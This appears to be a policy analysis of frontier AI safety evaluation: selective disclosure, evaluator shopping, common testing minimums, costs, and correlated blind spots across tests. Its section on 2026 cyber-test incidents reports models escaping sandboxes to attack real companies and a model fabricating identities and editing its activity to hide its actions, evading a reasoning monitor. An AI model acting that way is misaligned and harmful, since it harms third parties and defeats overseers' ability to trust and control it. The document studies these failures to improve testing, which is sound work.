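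Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 is a more direct example of selective disclosure. In the public version, Anthropic put the speed-up of its research below a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version, which METR also read, gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it added that exceeding two overall "seems plausible". METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". The public version did express some doubt; SiliconANGLE quotes Anthropic as "less confident in this assessment" than before.

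Anthropic therefore had a fuller account of its uncertainty and published a more reassuring one. That is good evidence of selective wording, but it doesn't show that the company chose a measurement method to get a favourable result. Anthropic gave METR the private version, which is how the difference became known.

A developer's conclusion can depend heavily on a single weak method. With its tests saturated, Anthropic based its February 2026 conclusion about automated research mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR, which criticised the survey, had found that the original report did not adequately support its conclusion. It wrote the updated review to account for changes it expected Anthropic to make.

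Developers can revise their thresholds as well as their methods. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists changes since the February report to its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. A company may have good reasons to revise a threshold as it learns more, but outsiders will find it hard to tell an improvement from a convenient change if the company writes the threshold it has to meet. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Mowshowitz (thezvi) expects companies to adjust thresholds that prove inconvenient.

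### Hiring a lenient tester

Outside testing doesn't remove the problem if the developer chooses the tester. Suppose four testing firms differ in strictness as much as the four methods in the example above. A developer that hires the firm with the lowest expected result gains as much as one that picks the method with the lowest expected result, even if all four firms are honest. This is called evaluator shopping. If it became common, lenient firms would get more work and strict firms would have a reason to become less strict.

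The concern rests mainly on incentives and on the terms under which evaluators work. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed another part of the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, working only from Anthropic's internal version. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. The company redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions after receiving its comments. But if a developer vetoed a critical review, the public might never learn that it existed.

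METR had stronger terms for its eleven-week investigation of research acceleration. It controlled its methods and conclusions and could disclose whether redactions affected its findings. But Anthropic could still decline requests for information, and it redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster. Brinsa reports that METR acknowledged readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

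Refusing payment solves only part of the problem, because an evaluator still needs the developer's permission to see unreleased models and internal data, and a developer that dislikes one assessment can refuse the next. According to Bot Mutiny, METR took no money from Anthropic for this work but accepted free use of the company's models. METR has received similar access from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.

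Anthropic did not do so here. In May 2026, METR published its criticism of the February report, and in August the company gave METR's staff much deeper access than before. This is a single case, and Anthropic may value a strict evaluator's approval more than other developers do. A regulator could make the outcome less dependent on goodwill by assigning evaluators itself. If developers still chose their evaluators, the regulator could ban vetoes and require developers to name every evaluator they had engaged, including those whose findings were never published.

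### How a common minimum would work

A common minimum would specify some tests that every developer must run, the least effort they must put into elicitation, and the facts they must disclose. It might require fifty attempts at each task, a scaffold at least as good as a published reference version, results with safeguards on and off, and a list of all runs. Developers could add whatever else they wanted.

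The minimum would limit favourable selection because developers would know which results count before seeing any. In the earlier example, fixing one method in advance lowers the chance of missing the dangerous model from 71% to 27%. That is still high, because a single method can be wrong by chance. Requiring several methods would help, but how much depends on how the regulator combines their results. The table gives the chance of each mistake, assuming independent errors with a standard deviation of 8 points and a threshold of 45.

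| Score that counts | Chance of missing a model whose true score is 50 | Chance of flagging a model whose true score is 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest of four, chosen by the developer | 71% | 0.5% |
| One method, fixed in advance | 27% | 27% |
| Average of four required methods | 11% | 11% |
| Highest of four required methods | 0.5% | 71% |

Averaging gives the best balance if both mistakes are equally bad. A regulator that worries much more about missing a dangerous model would put more weight on the highest score. Weak elicitation usually makes scores too low, so the highest score may also be closer to the truth than the table implies.

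A minimum can't guarantee that developers try hard. A developer could meet it by running fifty attempts with a poor prompt or by using the reference scaffold badly. Someone outside the company would have to read a sample of the failed attempts and judge whether the testers had missed obvious improvements. The disclosure requirement would make this easier, since the outsider would know which runs to ask for.

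### Whether the minimum becomes all that anyone does

The main objection to a common minimum is that developers could treat it as a maximum. Once a regulator has defined what is enough, an extra test costs the developer money and brings little benefit if it finds nothing. If it finds a dangerous ability, the developer has to add safeguards or delay the release.

A rule against favourable selection can make this worse. If extra tests could lower the score that counts, a developer would add easy tests until the average fell below the threshold. To prevent this, the regulator would want extra tests to count only when they reveal more danger. But then a developer that cares only about releasing its model would have an incentive not to run any extra tests.

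The objection is weak for developers who now do less than the minimum. Bowen and colleagues found no safety evaluation at all in the document that DeepSeek published with its V3 model. Even a modest minimum would mean more testing by such a developer, whether or not it went further. Developers could also raise their written standards a lot without inventing new practices. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company adopting the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

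The risk is greater at companies that already do more than the law requires. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI joined in early 2026, covering risks from the AI agents they use internally. The companies gave METR access to internal models and non-public information. Mowshowitz, who had been sceptical of Anthropic's risk reports, wrote that the August report contained much that the company "did not have to disclose", some of it alarming.

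These examples show that some developers will volunteer tests and information when the law requires little. They are weaker evidence of what the same developers would do under a binding minimum. A company may volunteer partly to show that it can be trusted without regulation, and that motive would weaken once it was regulated. Other motives would remain, such as avoiding liability and protecting its own systems from its models.

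The effect of a common minimum on useful testing overall depends on where the regulator sets it. A minimum at the median developer's level would improve testing at the weaker companies, but it could give the leading companies, which build many of the most capable models, an excuse to cut back. A minimum close to the best current practice would leave the leading companies less room to cut back, but it would cost the others more to meet.

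The regulator could also give developers a reason to keep testing after they meet the minimum. For example, it could allow them more time to fix dangers they find and report themselves than dangers that outside evaluators find. This would work if outside evaluators tested often enough that they were likely to find dangers developers hadn't reported.

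## What testing costs, and who gains or loses when requirements are unified

A common minimum would raise costs for some developers and lower them for others, depending on which parts of an assessment it covers. Running an existing test on a new model may cost a few thousand dollars, while building a test or running a trial with human participants can cost millions.

### What each part of an assessment costs

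The most detailed public figures for computing costs come from tests of ordinary skills such as coding and web browsing. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran nine models on nine of these tests, about 21,700 attempts in all, for about $40,000. Running everything eight times to get more reliable results would raise that to about $320,000. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) used the leaderboard's data to put the median cost of testing one agent (a model with its scaffold) on eight tests at about $800. One run of GAIA, a test of questions that require web searches, cost between $7.80 and $2,829, according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

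Cyber tests cost similar amounts. In UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an attempt of up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. A test with 100 tasks and ten attempts at each would cost about $10,000. A lower token limit would save money but miss some abilities, since models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the institute raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Success rates rose by roughly the same amount each time the limit doubled, so each further gain cost about twice as much as the one before.

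Newer models can also cost more per token. Bowley's *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* reports that Claude Opus 4.6's best attempt at one of UK AISI's cyber ranges used 100 million tokens and cost about $80. Anthropic charged five times as much per token for its later model Mythos, so an attempt of the same length would cost about $400.

Grading is cheap when a model does it. On PaperBench, where agents try to replicate AI research papers, Hugging Face puts the cost of running the agent at about $8,000 and the AI grader at $1,320. Human experts cost more. In an illustrative case, two specialists who each graded 500 answers, at 15 minutes per answer and $150 an hour, would charge a total of $37,500, and the developer would pay that again for the next model.

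Testers pay for some parts of an assessment once and can reuse them. METR had human experts make 71 attempts at RE-Bench, its test of AI research skills, to establish how well people do. One pass by an AI agent then costs between $140 and $840 in computing. In biology, METR (2026) estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test cost $0.4 million to build and that LAB-Bench, a test of laboratory knowledge, cost $2.9 million. But METR notes that models surpass experts on most such tests within months, so testers have to keep paying for new ones.

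A human trial can cost about as much as building a test. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the 153-participant trial described earlier. The novices worked in a biosafety level 2 laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, and the researchers paid them by the hour. METR puts the total cost at $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant, and says the project took four people more than a year.

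Even this trial was too small. The researchers had assumed that 19% of the internet-only group and 40% of the AI group would complete the core procedure, but only 6.6% and 5.2% did. With so few successes, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion. By a standard approximation, raising that chance to 80% would have required roughly 600 participants.

METR argues that most of a trial's costs are fixed, because adding another model is easy once researchers have recruited participants. This is true if participants can use any of the models, as they could in this trial, which offered models from three companies. But such a trial can't show which company's model helped. To compare models, researchers would need a separate group for each one, and therefore many more participants.

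*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes a study in which ten people without a scientific background worked on written tasks for two months and 47 with scientific training did coding tasks, usually one each. A study like this avoids the cost of a laboratory but cannot measure practical skill.

Outside audits add staff costs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls for auditors with deep expertise in AI evaluation, safety, security and governance, and additional expertise in subjects such as chemical and biological weapons. Few people have these skills, so they are likely to be expensive to hire. These audits also cover security and company practices, so a capability assessment alone should cost less.

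Delay may cost a large developer more than all of this. METR says companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model's training and its planned release, and four new frontier models came out during the eight-week trial. If a new model would bring in an extra $500 million a year, each week of delay would cost about $10 million in revenue, five times the price of the trial.

### When one regime costs less than several

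If a developer faces r separate regimes, each with a fixed cost of F a year, it pays rF a year. A common regime that costs G a year saves the developer money only if G is less than rF.

G depends on how much the regimes overlap. If a share s of the work is the same in every regime and the common regime keeps every requirement, then G = sF + r(1 − s)F. For example, if three regimes cost $500,000 each and 60% of the work is the same in all three, the developer now pays $1.5 million. Under the common regime it would pay $900,000, which is $300,000 for the shared work plus three times $200,000 for the rest.

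The table applies these illustrative costs to three imaginary developers.

| Developer | Annual revenue | Cost now | Cost under the common regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, in three regimes | $10 billion | $1.5 million (0.015% of revenue) | $900,000 (0.009%) |
| Small, in three regimes | $20 million | $1.5 million (7.5%) | $900,000 (4.5%) |
| Small, in one light regime | $20 million | $200,000 (1%) | $900,000 (4.5%) |

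The first two developers save the same $600,000, which is 3% of revenue for the small one and almost nothing for the large one. The third pays $700,000 more because it now has to meet requirements from places where it doesn't operate. Regulators could protect the third developer by cutting the cost of the common regime to $200,000, but they would lose most of the testing the stricter regimes require today.

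Developers that release models frequently have more to gain from a common regime. If a developer releases m models a year under r regimes, and each regime imposes a fixed cost F and requires its own tests at a cost of v per model, the total is r(F + mv). A common regime avoids repeating the tests only if regulators accept one another's results. If each regulator insists on running the tests itself, identical rules will save much less.

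Testers sometimes duplicate work for reasons unrelated to law. Hugging Face describes a developer, an academic group, an auditor and a journalist each paying to run the same tests on the same models because earlier testers published only a final score. If testers published full records in a shared format, others could reuse them, as *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* did with the leaderboard's data. For dangerous capabilities, testers could share these records only with people they trust, because the questions and answers may help an attacker.

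### How existing rules treat smaller developers

California's SB-53 covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. All of them must publish basic facts about a new model, such as its release date, intended uses and restrictions. Those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year have additional duties (DLA Piper, 2025), including publishing their assessments of catastrophic risk and the results (Mayer Brown, 2025). An earlier draft set the revenue threshold at $100 million, which was meant "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups", according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

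The EU's computing threshold is 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's. The EU's Code of Practice offers start-ups and other small firms "simplified compliance pathways", according to the compliance company Dastra. The Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) lets a developer use a less advanced method if that method can conclusively rule out the risk. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, a developer can also skip outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator.

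These thresholds weaken one common argument for unification. Lehane (2026), writing for OpenAI in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, argues that a patchwork of state laws diverts resources, "especially at start-ups and small companies". But California doesn't require a start-up with less than $500 million in revenue to publish a catastrophic risk assessment. If New York and Illinois have similar exemptions, aligning the three states' laws would save start-ups little assessment work. A single national regime without a revenue threshold would cost them more than they pay now.

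### Whether small developers of capable models should be exempt

A model that can break into company networks is equally dangerous whether its developer earns $20 million or $20 billion. In the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB-53, 2025), California's legislature found that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in the future and require further legislation. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, still treats which companies to cover as an open question.

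Dangerous abilities also spread quickly beyond the leading companies. UK AISI tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. In a simulated attack on a corporate network, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released less than seven months earlier. On narrower cyber tasks, The Decoder reports, open-weight models trailed by four to five months, compared with six to ten at the start of 2025. These results show that a regulator can't assume that only the market leaders pose a danger, though they don't show that a small company has built a model this capable.

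A revenue threshold is especially likely to miss a new, well-funded laboratory, which could train a model as capable as the leaders' before selling anything. The laboratory would stay exempt from the additional duties until the year after its revenue passed $500 million.

Such a laboratory could probably afford an assessment. At $2.50 an hour for an H100 chip, the rate Hugging Face uses, and an assumed 400 trillion useful operations per second, 10²⁶ operations cost about $170 million. The $900,000 regime in the example would add about 0.5% to that. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) similarly estimated that compliance would cost 0.07% to 1.34% of the total investment in a model, though the organisation was arguing for stricter rules and its estimate predates the final Act. Still, measuring the cost against revenue exaggerates the burden on a company that has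 little income but has raised enough money to train a frontier model.

The argument for an exemption is stronger when a model adds little to what attackers already have. If a small developer's model is clearly weaker than one that anyone can download, an expensive trial will probably reveal no new danger. This supports an exemption based on capability, though the developer would still have to run some test to show that the model qualifies.

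Open-weight developers are the hardest case for unified requirements. METR suggests running large trials about twice a year and relying on cheaper tests between them, but only where a developer can tighten safeguards after release. A developer that publishes its model's weights can't take them back, so it needs the evidence before release and must accept the full delay. It may also earn less from the model, because others can run it without paying. Exempting these developers would remove testing where mistakes can't be undone, but making them pay the full cost could stop some from releasing useful models.

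### Ways to lower the cost

Developers or governments can share the cost of expensive studies. The Frontier Model Forum, which is the companies' industry association, funded the biology trial with the nonprofit Sentinel Bio, according to the Forum's *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges*. Each funder had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the trial's design. If six developers split the cost of two such trials a year, each would pay about $630,000. Public funding would reduce the developers' influence further, but taxpayers would then pay to investigate risks that companies create. Money may not be the main constraint, though. METR says skilled staff are scarcer, so developers might have to wait for a public tester or release their models based on older evidence.

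Shared software reduces the work of setting up tests. Kapoor and colleagues say that preparing a single test could take a person a week, and that their common software cut this to hours. Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024), in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, argue that software that works across organisations could also make regulatory costs less likely to concentrate the industry. But shared software also exposes all its users to the same faults. After an expensive set of runs, Kapoor and colleagues had to discard one scaffold's results because test data had leaked into the scaffold.

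Testers can also run fewer tasks or stop attempts early when they look likely to fail. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* proposes keeping only tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents solved, which Hugging Face says cuts costs by a factor of 2 to 3.5 while preserving the ranking of agents. *EarlyEval* (2026) predicts the outcome of an attempt before it finishes, and on three tests it reduced computation while largely preserving each agent's score. These methods are better for comparing ordinary skill than for finding new dangers, because the first drops the hardest tasks, where a new ability would show up, and the second could cut off the late successes that UK AISI found only with large budgets.

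A cheap screening test could identify which models need a full assessment. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) propose using ordinary test scores to forecast how much a model would help an attacker. Developers would run human trials only as spot checks or when the forecast passed a threshold. If screening cost $20,000 per model and one model in five then needed the $900,000 assessment, the average cost per model would be $200,000. A small developer with a weak model would usually pay only the $20,000. Developers of the most capable models would save little, because their models would nearly always need the full assessment.

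A dangerous model could pass a screen that has a small token budget. UK AISI warns that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, so a screen that stopped at 2 million with a 10% threshold would clear it. A lower threshold would catch more dangerous models but send more harmless ones to the full assessment. Nobody yet has good data for choosing that threshold. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations of how much models help people with harmful tasks, and four of them don't give a sample size.

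A regulator could measure how often the screen fails by fully assessing a random sample of the models that pass. Sampling one in ten would add about $72,000 to the average cost per model. The regulator would do better to pay for these checks, because otherwise a small developer chosen at random would have to pay the full $900,000.

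## How a single common test spreads the same blind spot

Every test of dangerous capabilities misses some dangers. When developers use different tests, one developer may detect a danger that the others missed and warn them. In an evaluation monoculture, most testers rely on the same tests, tools or graders, so they miss the same things and no one is left to warn the others. How much a second test helps depends on how often the two fail together, a question software engineers have studied for decades.

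### Why separately built tests still fail together

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs every version and takes the majority answer. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates the idea to 1978. If one of three versions gives a wrong answer, the other two outvote it unless one of them also fails on that input. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) models what happens when some inputs are harder than others for every team.

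Their model also fits tests of AI models. A test drawn at random from all those that competent teams might build has some chance t of missing a particular hazard, meaning a dangerous ability that the AI really has. The more obscure the hazard, the higher t is. Two separately built tests both miss a given hazard with probability t². Averaged over all hazards, this is q² + Var(t), where q is the mean of t and Var(t) is its variance, which measures how much hazards differ in how hard they are to detect.

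Suppose the average miss rate, q, is 0.2. If every hazard were equally hard to detect, 4% of hazards would escape both developers' tests. Now suppose the chance that a test misses a hazard, t, is 0.05 for half the hazards and 0.35 for the other half. The mean is still 0.2, but the variance is 0.0225, so 6.25% escape both tests. If the developers share one test, both miss the same 20%.

The table extends the example to six tests. It also adds a case in which nobody has thought to test for a tenth of the hazards, so t is 1 for those and about 0.11 for the rest.

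| How t varies across hazards | One shared test | Two separate tests all miss | Six separate tests all miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 for every hazard | 20% | 4% | 0.006% |
| 0.05 for half, 0.35 for half | 20% | 6.25% | 0.09% |
| 1 for a tenth, 0.11 for the rest | 20% | 11% | 10% |

Separate tests help a lot when hazards differ moderately in difficulty, though less than if the tests failed independently. They can't help with a hazard nobody has imagined.

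These figures give the chance that nobody detects a hazard. They matter if the same model takes every test, or if a developer that finds a hazard warns the others. If six developers each test only their own model and tell nobody what they find, they miss no more hazards per model with a shared test than with separate tests of the same quality, but they miss them at the same time.

Testers may converge on one test even if nobody requires it. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, 2021) models the underlying problem with two firms that hire from the same pool of applicants. Each firm uses either its own judgement or a shared ranking algorithm. The algorithm is more accurate than either firm's judgement, so each firm can have good reason to adopt it whatever the other does. But if both use it, they can hire worse employees overall, because the second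 firm no longer brings an independent opinion.

Developers could face the same problem when they choose a test. Suppose a shared test misses 15% of hazards, while two developers' own tests each miss 20%. Each developer would learn more about its own model by switching to the shared test. But if both switched, the share of hazards that both miss would rise from 6.25% to 15%. By this measure, the shared test would have to miss fewer than 6.25% of hazards to do better than the two weaker tests that different teams built.

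If testers deliberately use different methods, the methods can miss fewer of the same hazards than they would if their misses were independent. Littlewood and Miller extended the model to this case in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*. If method A misses a given hazard with probability a and method B misses it with probability b, the average probability that both miss is the product of the two means plus the covariance of a and b. The covariance is negative when the hazards that are hard for one method are easy for the other. Suppose A misses 5% of planning abilities and 35% of practical ones, and B does the opposite. If half the hazards are of each type, each method misses 20% overall, but both miss only 1.75%, compared with 4% if their misses were independent.

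### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), measured how often separate teams make the same mistakes. They gave students at two universities the same specification for a simple anti-missile program, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students wrote 27 programs and were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 randomly generated tests, because a common set might have removed the same faults from all of them. The researchers then ran the programs on a million more cases and checked the results against a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

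Each program was very reliable on its own. Six never failed, and the worst failed in fewer than 1% of cases. Given these failure rates, two or more programs would have failed together in about 126 cases if their failures had been independent. This happened in 1,255 cases, about ten times as many. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

Some of the shared faults came from the same misunderstanding. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one student forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle at the middle point is 180 degrees. A shared education doesn't seem to explain the overlap, since every common fault the researchers had analysed appeared in programs from both universities. They thought some parts of the problem might be harder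 for everyone, or that ordinary testing might remove one-off mistakes and leave the subtle ones that many people make.

The programs were short, and most of the students had less than a year of programming experience outside their degrees. Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not extend to other programs. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused some of them of misdescribing it. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) reviewed the later work in *Modelling software design diversity* and found, as Knight and Leveson had, that engineers can't assume different versions fail independently. They also found clear evidence that using several versions improves reliability somewhat, though experts disagree about how much.

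Nobody has run a comparable experiment on dangerous capability tests, but the people who build them probably share at least as many mistakes as the students did. They read the same papers, start from similar lists of threats and often move between the same few organisations. If a hazard depends on knowledge that few of them have, most of their tests are likely to miss it.

Testers who work together may also make their tests more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging makes each version of a program more reliable but can make the versions more alike. If government institutes compared their tests and each filled the gaps the others had found, every test would improve, but the remaining gaps would increasingly be ones that all the tests share.

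### When models grade the answers

Assessments can also share errors when AI models do the grading, because different models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, models that picked wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them.

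Taking the majority verdict of three graders corrects fewer mistakes when the graders share blind spots. If each is wrong on 10% of answers and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on 2.8%. If half of each grader's errors are on answers that all three misgrade, and the rest are independent, the majority is wrong on about 5.8%, so the two extra graders remove less than half of the errors. The finding of Kim and colleagues suggests that using the best model from each of three companies wouldn't fully prevent shared errors.

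Shared errors can make a model look more or less dangerous than it is. A grader that makes the same chemistry mistake as the model under test will accept a procedure that doesn't work. A grader may also reject a working procedure because it doesn't recognize the method, and a second grader with similar training may do the same. Wrongly rejecting a procedure is the more worrying error because it hides a real ability, and it becomes more likely as new models become more capable than their graders. Testers can avoid it when a program can check the outcome directly, such as whether the model retrieved a secret file, but they have no such check for a written plan to produce a pathogen.

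### How much testers already share

Some of the cyber tests that developers use already overlap, though no law requires it. The British and American institutes used ExploitBench to assess Kimi K3. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company used the same benchmark for its model Mythos 5, along with CyberGym, which also tests whether models can find new vulnerabilities. If ExploitBench underestimates some ability, a developer and two governments could all underestimate it.

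Developers also hire the same contractors. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) describes Irregular as a start-up that top laboratories trust to evaluate their models, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google have all used its cyber tests. METR has had access to models or internal information at all four companies. In summer 2026, Anthropic and UK AISI each investigated a serious failure in their cyber testing, and both asked METR for an independent review.

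This is evidence of concentration among outside testers, but it doesn't show that assessments as a whole are a monoculture. Developers build many tests themselves and keep most of them private, so outsiders can't tell how similar they are. Contractors can also add variety. Anthropic says its partners offer environments and scenarios "more diverse than we could build alone". That variety helps each developer, but it helps the field less if four developers buy the same scenarios.

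### The cyber-test incidents of 2026

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had broken into real companies' systems during cyber tests. All four had been using test environments from Irregular. After Meta's disclosure, Irregular called the problem the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had reported (Gold, 2026, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). Irregular also confirmed that the Google incidents involved the same security issues (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*).

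The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden information. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had been told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In one scenario, Irregular had invented a target company whose name matched a real domain. Some models attacked the real company, apparently taking it for part of the exercise. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* reports that this happened in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, which helps explain why nobody noticed.

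Irregular traced the incidents to a single scenario, but Anthropic described three incidents in three different scenarios. In one, its model attacked a company whose name matched that of the invented company in the test. In another, it published a malicious package in a public software repository, and in the third it scanned about 9,000 targets before breaking into one. The computer scientist Alan Woodward objected to Irregular's account in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, saying that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". Changing the invented company's name would have prevented only one of the three. The open connection was the fault shared across scenarios and customers.

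That fault went undetected for months. Google's incidents happened in May, and Anthropic later found one from January. Anthropic acknowledged that it and Irregular could have found the fault sooner by checking the connections before testing and reviewing the logs more thoroughly. Any of the four customers could have noticed the fault, but this did not protect them while each relied on the same supplier to keep the environment closed.

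An incident outside this shared arrangement led to the discovery. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a different test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs, found the open connection within two days and told Irregular on July 27. Irregular told OpenAI on July 29 (OpenAI, 2026). Once someone has found a fault, a common supplier can therefore spread the repair as quickly as it spread the fault.

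UK AISI had a similar failure, though it did not use Irregular's environment. It had built its own cyber ranges and deliberately left internet access on so that models could download tools as a human attacker would. In 10 of 122 runs, models acted against real people or organisations, or used real online services in ways the institute had not authorised. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) calls the choice of settings "common practice in frontier AI evaluations". The institute had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and was too slow to revisit that judgement.

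UK AISI and Irregular's customers had therefore separately made some of the same mistakes, much like the students in Knight and Leveson's experiment. Neither set-up had live monitoring that could stop a model when it went beyond the exercise. Anthropic's prompts did not limit where a model could look for the hidden information, and UK AISI's prompts did not explain how it could use the internet. Using different suppliers would have kept the misconfiguration from spreading, but they might still have underestimated the models in the same way.

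The same model also behaved differently in the two set-ups. In UK AISI's test, Mythos 5 created fake identities to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code, then edited its earlier activity to look harmless when someone challenged it. In the Irregular test, the model published its malicious package openly, and Anthropic (2026) found no attempt to conceal evidence. Neither organisation designed its test to look for deception, so this was a lucky discovery. Still, someone who saw only the Irregular runs would have had a less worrying picture of the model.

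Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed that Mythos 5 might behave so recklessly. The company had never tried a cyber exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the permitted systems. For that hazard, t was close to 1 at Anthropic until an accident exposed the behavior. Anthropic also found that a new monitor, which reads a model's reasoning to detect sabotage or extreme recklessness, would have missed the incident. The model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude wrongly that the environment was simulated. The two systems made the same error because one influenced the other, which can happen even if their training is very different.

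The response to the incidents could create a new blind spot. Semafor reported in August that Irregular had cut off internet access for all the models it tests until it had a better way to contain them. Irregular says some scenarios are less realistic without the internet, because real attackers use it. While the restriction lasts, several leading developers could underestimate the same online abilities in their models. UK AISI instead planned detailed controls on what a model can reach, so its tests may still detect some of these abilities.

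The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) used the incidents to argue for federal testing standards and containment requirements. A rule that testers must check for open connections before every run would have addressed the fault at Irregular without requiring anyone to use the same tasks. The incidents therefore support common safety procedures more than they support a common test. They also show that the lack of a formal standard doesn't guarantee variety.

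### Whether extra assessments restore variety

Supporters of a common test can reply that a regulator could require it as a core and ask each developer to add an independent assessment. In the example where t is 0.05 or 0.35, the core alone would miss 20% of hazards, but only 6.25% would escape both the core and a separately built extra test. The developer would do no better by building both tests itself. If six developers each added a different test and shared what they found, only about 0.03% of hazards would escape the core and all six extras.

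This reply is sound as long as the extra tests really differ from the core test. A developer that only rewrites the core test's questions may still miss close to 20%. Time is also a problem, because Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours to complete its evaluations, and a long compulsory core could leave little time for anything else.

Developers can now produce extra tests cheaply, but these may add little variety. Shape of Code notes that language models have greatly reduced the cost of writing several versions of a program. A tester could similarly ask a model to write ten new sets of tasks, but all ten would probably miss whatever that model overlooks. Kim and colleagues found that different models' errors are correlated, which suggests that using another company's model would only partly help.

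A regulator could start by requiring developers to disclose who wrote each test's tasks, who supplied its environment, and which scaffold and grader the testers used. Before the 2026 incidents, four developers could each have truthfully reported that an outside specialist had tested their model. A reader might have counted four independent checks without realising that all four depended on one supplier. Disclosure would reveal this kind of overlap, but not whether two unconnected teams had made the same mistake.

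To detect shared mistakes, testers need cases where they already know the answer. They could train models to have particular harmless abilities that only some prompts bring out, then record which tests detect them. If two tests each miss 20 of 100 hidden abilities, both should miss about four of the same ones if they fail independently, and about 20 if they are effectively the same test. That difference is easy to detect, but smaller overlaps are harder to measure. By a standard approximation, a tester would need roughly 700 hidden abilities for an 80% chance of distinguishing a joint miss rate of 6.25% from one of 4%.

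Even a large experiment of this kind would cover only abilities that someone had thought to hide. Knight and Leveson could count every failure because they had a trusted reference program, and nobody has an equivalent for the dangers of a new model. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, by Butler and Finelli, argues that experiments can't justify assuming independence when failures have to be extremely rare. A regulator would therefore be unwise to multiply a core test's miss rate by an extra test's and treat the result as the remaining risk.

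Requiring different methods would be safer than hoping that separate teams will choose them. If the core is an automated cyber range, the extra assessment could be a study of people working with the model, or an open-ended attack by specialists who haven't seen the core tasks. These methods are more likely to have different weaknesses, as in Littlewood and Miller's model. The regulator could then record dangerous abilities discovered only after release and check which assessments had missed each one. If the core and the extras kept missing the same abilities, the regulator would have reason to replace the extras, even if different organisations had built them.

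## What happens when developers optimize for a known test

If regulators require a common core test, every developer will know in advance what it measures. Under Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once people turn it into a target. Developers usually want a low score on a hazard test, and they can get one either by making the model less dangerous or by changing something that affects only the score.

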